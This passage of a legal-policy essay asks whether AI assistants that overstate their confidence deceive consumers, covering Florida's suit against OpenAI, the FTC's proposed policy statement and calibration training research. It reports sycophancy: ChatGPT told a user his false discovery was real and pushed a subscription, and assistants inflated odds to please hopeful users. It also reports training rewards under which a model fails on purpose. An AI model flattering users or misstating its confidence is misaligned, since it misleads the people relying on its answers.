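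The results of Steyvers and colleagues seem at first to help the company, because honest wording did not improve people's own answers. Participants in the multiple-choice groups estimated whether the model was right and then gave an answer of their own. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When the researchers looked only at responses with matched wording, participants had a better idea of which of the model's answers to doubt, but their own answers were no more accurate than before.

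This is because the participants had no better way to answer. When they rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who must pick one of four options and knows nothing about the subject. But a lower confidence figure gives the tenant a reason to take the landlord's offer and the user with the rash a reason to see a doctor, and both are safer than relying on the model's answer.

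The 82% figure is some evidence of materiality, because it suggests that people without expertise mostly follow the model's suggestions. A 2026 randomised experiment on medical questions by Bean and colleagues points to the harm this can do. Florida's complaint against OpenAI cites it for the finding that lay people who used AI were misdiagnosed as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the AI advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The study did not isolate the effect of stated confidence, so it is more direct evidence that an AI's advice matters than that a stated percentage does.

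### General warnings and specific claims

The companies' warnings are fairly blunt. In its comments to the FTC, ICLE quotes OpenAI's terms of use, which state that outputs "may not always be accurate" and that users should evaluate them for accuracy. Anthropic goes further in its terms, warning that outputs may contain material inaccuracies "even if they appear accurate" and instructing users not to rely on them without independent confirmation. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

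ICLE concludes that no major provider promises perfect accuracy, so a reasonable consumer would not expect it. It accepts that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim, but thinks the companies' broad statements about accuracy are unlikely to outweigh much more specific and detailed disclaimers.

That reasoning works for a slogan about truth-seeking, but it favours the enforcer when applied to the tenant's answer, because there the claim is more specific than the disclaimer. "Outputs may not always be accurate" applies to everything the assistant says, while "You have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back" is about this tenant's deposit. A charge of overconfidence also doesn't depend on anyone expecting perfect accuracy. The tenant accepted a 15% chance of losing, and his complaint is that the chance was really 38%.

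The FTC's 1983 statement on deception also says that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, and that pro forma disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. A company that first attracts a customer by deception may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. The test is the impression a reasonable person is left with after seeing everything they would normally see.

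Terms of use rarely affect what users take a confidence statement to mean. Most people accept them once, perhaps without reading them, and consult the assistant months later. Some may never have been shown them. Florida alleges that people can start using ChatGPT without an account, before OpenAI presents any terms. A company would struggle to argue that such a user understood the 85% figure in light of a clause he never had the chance to read.

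An instruction to check the answer independently has a further weakness when the answer is a probability. The tenant can check a filing deadline against the court's rules, but to check the 85% he would need the outcomes of several hundred similar disputes. Google's warning against relying on Gemini for legal advice would protect a company better, because it at least addresses legal advice specifically. But if the assistant then answers the tenant's legal question with a precise figure, many users will reasonably conclude that the warning is a formality.

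An episode in Florida's complaint shows how a specific reassurance can outweigh a general warning. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, discussed mathematics with ChatGPT for weeks and came to believe that he had made a historic discovery. He repeatedly asked whether this was real or only role-play. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it was not role-playing and that he was "not hallucinating this". It had also told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. ChatGPT's claims were false. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have given Brooks a reason to ask whether the discovery was real, but he was already asking, and the answer he received was more specific than any notice.

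### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida suit is the fullest attempt so far to treat a missing warning as deception. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed it on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The complaint describes a campaign called "Generations of Farming", in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnoses crop problems. Other advertisements show it pricing products for a family tamale business, fixing cars and drawing up self-care plans, and the state says several social media posts promote it for managing health care. Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or hallucinate.

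The state contrasts this with evidence of unreliability: research in which around 45% of answers about news events contained errors, fines on lawyers who cited invented cases in filings, and tax advice that ended with "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant). In its deception count, the state alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, while knowing that it often gives inaccurate information. The state also alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics.

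Florida's test is close to the federal one, but it has no explicit materiality requirement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment". The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The method of counting violations would be disputed, but if a court counted each overconfident answer separately, one such answer to each of 1,000 tenants could lead to penalties of up to $10 million.

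To succeed on its theory about the advertisements, Florida would have to show that they conveyed a level of reliability that ChatGPT lacks. That is harder than it may look, because an advertisement in which ChatGPT identifies a crop disease does not state that it always gets such things right, and viewers do not expect a thirty-second advertisement to list a product's faults. If Florida shows this, the FTC's view of first contacts would help, because users see a warning inside the app only after the advertisement has influenced them. The complaint does not allege that ChatGPT's stated probabilities are badly calibrated, so a win for Florida would not settle the tenant's case.

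Much of the suit's first six months went to deciding which court should hear it. By July it was in federal court, and Florida was trying to move it back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Florida's two main demands are that OpenAI stop building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Neither demand concerns how confident ChatGPT sounds. No ruling on the request, or on whether the advertisements were deceptive, appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

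### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Italy's competition and consumer authority pursued a similar theory against DeepSeek in a case it opened in June 2025. It reached a result sooner, when DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent disclaimer below its chat window.

The Italian outcome supports the view that a clause in the terms of use is not enough. DeepSeek's terms, as ICLE quoted them in 2026, warn that outputs "may contain errors or omissions and are for your reference only", though the terms may have been different when the authority began its investigation. Even so, the authority accepted a remedy that puts the warning where people will see it each time they use the service.

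The authority was dealing with an omission, though, which a general warning can correct. Users who did not know that chatbots invent facts learn it from the disclaimer below the chat window, but that disclaimer cannot correct a specific confidence figure that is too high.

### Three versions of the tenant's answer

Suppose again that tenants who are told "85%" recover their deposits 62% of the time. The company could present the 85% figure alone, above a footer disclaimer, or with its test results.

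A chatbot that tells a tenant "You have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back", without any qualification, would probably mislead. The claim is express, so no survey is needed to establish its meaning. The tenant has no reason to think the figure is too high, and evidence from Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people tend to trust a model's default answers too much. The company's best hope would be a survey showing that nearly all users already discount a chatbot's odds by about 20 points.

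A footer such as "This assistant can make mistakes" would probably change little. If the 85% is mistaken, the footer does not show whether it is too high or too low. The footer is also the same under every answer, good or bad, so it cannot help the tenant decide which ones to doubt. And if he listens to the answer in a voice conversation, he may not encounter the footer.

Even a user who takes the footer seriously would not adjust nearly enough. Suppose he reads it to mean that one figure in 20 is worthless, and treats a worthless figure as a coin flip. His estimate of his chances becomes

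0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 83%

To get down to 62%, he would have to believe that about two thirds of the assistant's figures are worthless. Nobody would draw that conclusion from a footer saying the assistant can make mistakes. The footer may still help the company with other complaints, such as one from a user who says he thought the assistant was infallible.

The remaining version puts a sentence next to the number: "In our tests on decided deposit cases, tenants who were given figures close to 85% won 62% of the time." This gives the tenant information he can use while he is deciding, and it would probably not mislead most users. But some people will remember only the first number, just as readers of a false headline may never reach the accurate text below it. If a survey found that 15% of users still came away believing 85%, the company could be liable even though it disclosed the actual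 win rate. Having the assistant state 62% in the first place would remove the problem.

The sentence is more useful when the test results are close to the stated confidence. If 84% of tenants who received such figures won, the tenant learns that test results support the 85%, and he can reasonably rely on it more than on a percentage given alone. To make this claim, the company must have test results from disputes like his.

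The sentence's wording also matters. "Our estimates prove right 90% of the time" sounds like the same kind of disclosure, but it might mean only that the assistant usually picks the winner, or the 90% might be an average across deposit disputes and much easier questions. A tenant who read it beneath his 85% estimate would probably trust that estimate more, without learning how often tenants who are told 85% get their money back.

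## Whether overconfidence is a technical limit or a design choice

A tenant who is told 85% when the figure should have been 62% is misled by 23 points, whether the company inflated the number on purpose or had no way to prevent the error. But under a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026, the cause of an AI system's errors can matter a great deal. A company could argue in its defence that its assistant is overconfident because of the limits of current technology, not because of anything the company decided.

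### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The proposal stems from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025. The order directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", according to the agency's announcement (FTC, 2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took comments until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets Section 5 and would not bind the courts.

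The FTC argues that AI companies have stated or implied to consumers that their systems are designed to give the best answer that current technology and the company's resources allow. If a company secretly designs its system to serve some other aim (output steering), that claim is false. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the FTC considers the claim material because consumers use it to choose a system that suits their purposes. If it is false, they may pay for a service that doesn't behave as advertised, or rely on worse answers.

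Most of the FTC's examples involve ideology, such as a developer that alters answers to promote "equity". But Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the FTC's theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Pleasing users with encouraging odds could be one of those objectives. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) thinks any perceived bias in an AI system could prompt an FTC inquiry, and consistently stating odds that are too high is a bias in the statistical sense.

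In a footnote, the FTC says that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5, because they come from "technological and resource limitations" rather than a decision to prioritise aims contrary to users' reasonable expectations. It also accepts that a system may have several aims at once, such as brevity, clarity and accuracy, and that users often expect this.

A company that steers its system can avoid deceiving people by telling them so. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC says the company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those its users requested or would expect. The company can't put this notice in fine print, and the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.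 If a company had tuned its assistant to sound sure because users like it, it would have to say something like "we designed this assistant to give encouraging odds". Few companies would want to show that sentence next to the tenant's 85%, so most would probably find it easier to correct the number.

In the most disputed part of the proposal, the FTC suggests that Section 5 overrides state laws that would require an AI company to deceive its users, and it mentions Colorado's AI Act. Sayyed and 21 attorneys general, in comments from the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), reply that the agency can't override state law with a policy statement. This dispute hardly affects the tenant, because state consumer protection acts forbid deception.

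### The company's aims and the tenant's odds

Sayyed endorses both the footnote on hallucinations and the settled rule that motive is irrelevant to deception, but the two seem to conflict. If a company's reasons don't matter, it is hard to see why a deliberate error should be worse than an accidental one.

They are consistent if the footnote is only about the company's stated aim. "We aim for the best answer our technology allows" is still true if the technology fails, but it is false if the company aims for something else. The company's purpose matters because it is part of the claim, just as a charity's purpose matters when it tells donors their money will go to flood victims.

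"You have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back" is a claim about the tenant's odds, or about the evidence for them, not about anyone's aims. It is just as false if a technical limit produced it rather than a design choice. On this reading, the footnote protects the company from a charge that it misstated its aims, but not from a charge that the 85% was false. An enforcer who persuades a court that the 85% is the company's own claim doesn't need to prove that the overconfidence was a design choice. If the court refuses to attribute the answer to the company, the enforcer may have to rely on the charge that the company misstated its aims, and then the cause of the overconfidence could decide the case.

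The FTC could also read its footnote more broadly, as a decision not to pursue any technical errors. It has the discretion to do that, but its decision would not prevent a state from suing over the same 85% figure.

The claim about aims is also harder to prove than the FTC suggests. Sayyed objects that the agency has inferred one promise for a whole industry from different companies' marketing, without surveys showing that consumers understand it that way. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign for civil liberties and an open internet, say in joint comments that consumers choose between companies' different promises. They note that xAI has advertised its model Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic has advertised Claude as safe, accurate and secure. An enforcer would therefore need to show what the particular company in the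 tenant's case had led people to expect.

Sayyed also thinks the FTC applies its theory selectively, because it treats an undisclosed aim of promoting equity as deceptive but exempts some undisclosed safety restrictions, although both can keep users from getting what they asked for. He would make an undisclosed aim unlawful only if there is evidence that consumers expected something else and the difference is material. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objects that judgements about "the best possible output" are subjective.

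Both objections are weaker against a charge of overconfidence than against a charge of ideological bias. A survey can measure whether users expect an assistant's odds to match outcomes, and comparing those odds with court records can show whether they do. Neither requires an official to decide which political view is accurate.

### Why training produces overconfidence

Some false answers are probably unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should sometimes produce false statements, even under ideal conditions. "Calibrated" here refers to the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not to the confidence figures it states to users. The result therefore helps a company explain why its assistant got a filing deadline wrong, but not why the assistant said it was 90% sure. A model that can't avoid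 errors could still state 60% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that false answers persist because most tests of language models reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The paper compares models to students facing a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

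Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about filing deadlines. A model reliably answers 600 of them correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 400 has a 25% chance of being right. If it guesses on those 400, it scores about 700 and gives about 300 false deadlines. If it declines to answer them, it scores 600 and gives no false deadlines. A developer who chose between the two versions by score would choose the one that gives false deadlines.

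The result changes if the test deducts c points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The model that always guesses now scores 700 − 300 = 400, and the one that declines still scores 600. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. So the incentive to guess comes from the marking scheme, which somebody chose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

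Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores established tests, because adding new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place. A single company can't make that change alone, and if it trained its model to decline to answer more often, the model might fall in the public rankings. This partly excuses companies whose models guess, but each company chooses the rewards it uses in training and doesn't have to copy a public test's scoring.

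Right-or-wrong grading also explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. Under the scheme above, a wrong answer scores zero whether the model said it was 55% or 99% sure, so the grading neither corrects nor inflates the stated confidence.

Training on human ratings can raise an assistant's stated confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this training as rewarding confident responses whether or not they are correct. A rater who compares "you have an 85% chance" with "you have a 62% chance" usually has no court ruling to check them against. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more faith in answers that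 sounded sure, so raters may well prefer the higher figure.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect. A common kind of reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, and assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If raters choose the 85% version 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and a number, β, sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the assistant gave the two versions equally often before this training. If the training works perfectly, the odds of the 85% version become e^(0.405/β) to 1. When β is 1, those odds are 1.5 to 1, so the assistant says "85%" 60% of the time, matching the raters. When β is 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, and the assistant says "85%" 98% of the time. The difference comes from the developer's choice of β,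 since the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before post-training and clearly worse afterwards. The result is dated, and it concerned the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options, not the confidence it stated to users. But it shows that a company could measure how its own training had affected calibration.

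Another cause of overconfidence is closer to a technical limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says models lack a way to distinguish what they don't know from what is inherently uncertain. The tenant's case involves both, since the assistant may not know the local law and nobody can be sure how the judge will see the evidence. An assistant that can't tell these apart may become too sure of the outcome once it has found the right statute.

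### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering or agreeing with the user. In December 2025, a group of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

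The attorneys general's letter is mainly about deaths, psychosis and conversations with children, and it doesn't mention stated probabilities. But it defines a delusional output as anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", which is broad enough to include an inflated stated confidence of 85%. The attorneys general say they are concerned that the companies are violating state laws, including those against unfair and deceptive practices. They blame training on human feedback, which they say is known to favour answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. They add that giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a model more sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend.

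The attorneys general therefore treat an unintended result of training as a possible violation, while the FTC's footnote would excuse many unintended errors. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to changes that include testing models for sycophancy before release, showing a permanent warning on the screen where users type, and separating decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. Their letter is not a ruling, so a company could still dispute that any of the conduct described in it is unlawful.

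Sycophancy inflates odds when an assistant treats a user's hopes as evidence. Suppose 62% of tenants in a certain situation recover their deposits, and the assistant says "62%" when it reads a neutral summary of the facts. A tenant gives the same facts but adds, "My landlord is obviously lying, so I'm going to win, right?" and the assistant says "77%." Some increase could be justified if tenants who feel this sure win more often, perhaps because they have better evidence. If they don't, the extra 15 points come only from his tone.

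Tests can easily miss errors caused by how hopeful or gloomy a user sounds. A company that tested its assistant only on neutrally worded court summaries would find it well calibrated, even if hopeful users were getting figures 15 points too high. Averages can also hide the error. If the correct estimate is 62%, and the assistant tells 500 hopeful tenants 77% and 500 gloomy ones 47%, the average is correct although every individual estimate is wrong. To find the error, a tester has to give the assistant the same facts in neutral, hopeful and gloomy wording and compare the answers.

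The same problem affects the user with the rash. If he writes that he is sure it's nothing, an assistant that agrees with him will raise its estimate that the rash is harmless. The error is therefore largest for users like him, who are already inclined not to see a doctor and are the least likely to question the answer.

An assistant can overestimate a user's odds without sycophancy if the user tells a one-sided story. If a tenant doesn't mention the holes in the wall, the assistant's estimate may be accurate for the facts it received but badly wrong for his case. Asking about damage before giving a figure would help, but it would not stop an assistant from adding 15 percentage points to please him.

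### A known error that the company leaves in place

Releasing an overconfident assistant is a company's decision, whatever caused the overconfidence. Suppose the company's tests show that tenants who are told they have an 85% chance of winning actually win 62% of the time. An engineer finds that a simple correction to the stated figure removes most of the gap, but managers reject it because users rated the uncorrected version higher. The company may never have meant to inflate anyone's odds, but it has now chosen higher ratings over accurate odds. If users reasonably expect the assistant to give its best estimate, that choice fits the FTC's description of a decision to prioritise aims contrary to their expectations.

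The attorneys general who commented on the proposal warn the FTC against a sweeping exemption because the technology changes quickly, and hallucinations may become "abatable" results of developers' design choices. The same error could then be a technical limit one year and a design choice the next. How to classify the tenant's 85% depends on what the company could have corrected by the time he read it.

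Public Knowledge and the other two groups oppose the proposal, but part of their argument supports the idea that overconfidence is a design choice. They say the FTC has no neutral version of a model to restore, because a developer must choose which behaviour to reward when turning a raw model into a useful assistant. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen also accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build these systems. If the critics are right, a company can't easily claim that the technology dictated how its assistant expresses confidence.

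The groups also complain that the FTC treats a language model like a measuring instrument that can be clearly right or wrong. That objection is good when the output is an essay or a view on a disputed question, but poor when it is a probability, because the share of tenants who win can be measured and compared with the stated figure. The groups themselves accept a similar use of testing when they suggest that benchmark results could support claims developers already make about their models.

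If a company discovers the 23-point gap and no one knows how to reduce it, the company has still chosen to let its assistant state odds, but it hasn't chosen inflated odds over accurate ones. The FTC's reference to "resource" limitations may also help a company whose only remedy is to retrain a large model at great expense. It should not help much if the company could simply have stopped its assistant from giving percentages for lawsuits.

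Sayyed's proposed revision would give companies more protection by having the FTC state that ordinary optimisation for several aims does not violate Section 5. A company could then describe its preference for confident wording as an ordinary aim that it balances against accuracy. Much would depend on whether "ordinary" meant what developers usually do or what users would expect them to do.

Proof of a choice would usually come from the company's own records. The law firm Steptoe (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they properly document competing optimisation objectives and steering decisions. A company that followed this advice might create records showing that it knew about the 23 points and what it gained by leaving them in. If it never ran the tests, it would have no such records, but also no evidence to support the 85%.

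### The companies' replies

Better calibration doesn't have to make an assistant less useful, though a company could argue that it would. In the example of the 1,000 filing deadlines, the model that declined to guess avoided 300 wrong answers but also missed 100 right ones, and some users would rather have the guesses. If the model instead gave its best guess on all 400 doubtful questions and labeled each one 25% likely to be right, users would get all 700 right answers and know which ones to check.

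A crude correction, such as giving every tenant the same 62%, does make the system less useful. Training to improve calibration might also damage other abilities. The company would have a serious defence if it had tried several corrections and measured the damage. However, *Confidence Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had half the calibration error of its predecessor at about the same accuracy. This suggests that accuracy doesn't always require a large calibration error, although it doesn't show that anyone knew how to avoid one when the older model came out.

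No system is perfectly calibrated, and because of chance, even a perfect forecaster would violate a law that required stated confidence to match outcomes exactly. But chance can't explain a gap of 23 points over 1,000 tenants. A company could more plausibly cite imperfect calibration in response to a complaint about a gap of two or three points, which would seldom change anyone's decision.

A company's third reply is that users know models make mistakes. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers and wants the FTC to withdraw its proposal, supplies some of the best evidence for this. It cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 27% of Americans said they could trust AI hardly ever, 49% only some of the time, 18% most of the time and 3% almost all of the time. It also cites a public database of 1,797 legal decisions involving AI-generated hallucinations.

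The FTC relied on a report that 91% of users of one company's AI system do not check its answers. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the underlying study tracked only 11 of the 24 user behaviours its researchers identified as promoting safe and effective use, and could not detect checks that people made outside the conversation. The study also did not measure whether people used the answers. These are good reasons not to treat the 91% figure as proof that users trust the system.

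However, the poll doesn't prove that users discount an assistant's odds. It covered AI in general, and someone who trusts AI "some of the time" may do so when it gives a precise figure. The 21% who trust it most or almost all of the time are also a larger share of the public than the 10% or 15% of buyers that a court thought could be enough in the Firestone tyre case. An enforcer would still have to show that such people believed the 85%, but the company couldn't assume from this poll that nobody did.

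### Unfairness as an alternative to deception

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even if they involve no false statement. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026). The FTC took no position on unfairness in its July proposal.

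Under this route, an enforcer wouldn't have to establish whether the assistant's answer is the company's own claim, or whether the 85% was a fact or an opinion. The practice at issue would be releasing an assistant that the company knew, or could have found out, gave inflated odds. But the enforcer would have to prove likely injury separately, which it doesn't need to do for deception.

Courts have accepted that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, can be substantial. The tenant with a $2,000 deposit has an offer of $1,000 and would face $300 in court costs. If 1,000 tenants like him refuse the offer because they read that their chance of winning is 85%, the 620 who win each end up $700 better off than if they had accepted, and the 380 who lose each end up $1,300 worse off. The gains come to $434,000 and the losses to $494,000, so the group loses $60,000, or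 $60 per tenant, which a company would call trivial. If the landlords had offered $1,300, the tenants would still have refused at 85%, and the average loss would have been $360.

Injury is easier to show in the rash case. Suppose 1,000 users read "90% likely to be harmless" and only 70% of the rashes are harmless. Then 300 people have a dangerous rash, compared with the 100 implied by the stated figure. Not all of them will delay treatment, and some would have delayed anyway, but a few serious illnesses would outweigh many $60 losses. Sayyed notes that the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness ordinarily excludes emotional harm, so the tenant's disappointment at losing would not count.

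The company would argue that users can avoid the injury by asking a professional or choosing another assistant. But by Sayyed's account of the standard, having alternatives is not enough if a practice is undisclosed and difficult to detect. Overconfidence is very hard for one user to detect because he sees only his own case. A clear notice that the odds the assistant gives on legal questions are about 20 points too high would make the harm much easier to avoid, but a general warning about mistakes would not.

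Technical limits matter again in the last part of the test. A free estimate of a tenant's chances has value, and if nobody knows how to make such estimates more accurate, forbidding them might do more harm than good. But if the company could have corrected the figure, tenants would have had the free estimate anyway. The only benefits to weigh against their losses are then what the company saved by not making the correction and anything users gained from the more confident version. An unfairness case therefore depends partly on what the correction would have cost, regardless of the company's motive.

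The FTC has already brought an unfairness claim against a company that failed to test an AI system. According to EPIC, the agency objected that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in its stores, had not monitored, assessed or tested the accuracy of the system's matches. An enforcer could make the same complaint about an AI assistant if nobody had compared the odds it gave with actual outcomes. The cases differ because Rite Aid's customers had not asked the system for anything, while the tenant asked the assistant for his chances and chose to act on the answer.

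## Training a model to state its uncertainty truthfully

Whether a company could have corrected the tenant's 85% depends partly on what training can achieve. Since 2025, researchers have published several ways of making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. They have tested these methods mostly on small models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and on questions with checkable answers.

### A reward for right answers and right odds

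In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. Their model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses how the answer might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

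R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with 85% confidence earns about 0.98. A wrong answer loses 0.72 at 85% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

Let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The first term is worth p on average, and the average Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The average score is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right 62% of the time scores 0.384 on average if it states 62% and 0.332 if it states 85%. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by finding answers that are more likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

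Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. After ordinary training, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier penalty, it was right 62.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.03. On mathematics, the penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

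### Rewards and algorithms that backfire

The Brier penalty doesn't work without the reward for correct answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. If a model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being right, its expected score is then −p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. The model could therefore be perfectly calibrated and get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

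If the penalty is doubled, the model does best by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong. This is because the expected reward for a truthful q becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Trained with this reward, the model answered 9.6% of the hardest paragraph questions correctly, compared with 21.0% after ordinary training. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell to about zero.

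Two rewards that are both highest at q = p can still leave different errors, because training seldom reaches the exact optimum. Some rewards penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with these tended to end up more overconfident than models trained with rewards that do the opposite. An enforcer would want to know why a company chose one of these rewards over another.

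The training algorithm can also make a model overconfident, even when the reward is well designed. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model make several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each attempt's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bereket and Leskovec show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that this division causes overconfidence when outcomes depend on chance, as court rulings partly do.

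Suppose 62% of tenants in a given situation win, and a model states 80% confidence that the tenant will win in half of its attempts and 90% in the other half. If the tenant wins, the Brier penalty for 90% is smaller by 0.03. If the tenant loses, it is larger by 0.17. On average 90% does worse, since 0.62 × 0.03 − 0.38 × 0.17 is about −0.05, so training should push the model away from it. But dividing by the standard deviation of the penalties makes the two differences the same size. Training then favors whichever answer has the smaller penalty more often. Since 90% has the smaller penalty 62% of the time, training pushes the model towards it.

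Without the division, the updates are approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, also omits the division and adds that the distortion it causes can sometimes flatten a model's forecasts instead of making them overconfident. A company could therefore truthfully say that it rewarded its assistant for giving honest odds, even if the training taught the assistant to inflate them.

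### Training the figure directly

ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues developed, trains the confidence tokens themselves. The model answers a question, and when it is about to state its confidence, the software reads the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100. It then computes the average Brier penalty over all these possible statements:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

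If the model puts 70% of its weight on "90" and 30% on "60" and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675. Training reduces the loss by shifting weight to lower figures. The method needs only one attempt at each question, and nobody has to decide the right confidence in advance.

The results depended heavily on the model. Li and colleagues trained three models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. On school mathematics, the Qwen model's error stayed at 0.13. The researchers also used ConfTuner to calibrate answers from GPT-4o, whose internals they could not access. A tenants' advice service that rents its model from another company might be able to calibrate its answers the same way.

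In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence accurately, but the model learned to state high confidence every time. He had it answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, his plan kept only the questions on which its most common answer was right, so almost all the remaining targets were high. After training, the model's score for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli then stopped the project, as the rules he had set in advance required.

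Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The separation score rose to 0.774, but accuracy still fell, and the model now stated its confidence almost always as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Users could tell right answers from wrong ones much more easily, but both confidence levels were off by more than 17 percentage points.

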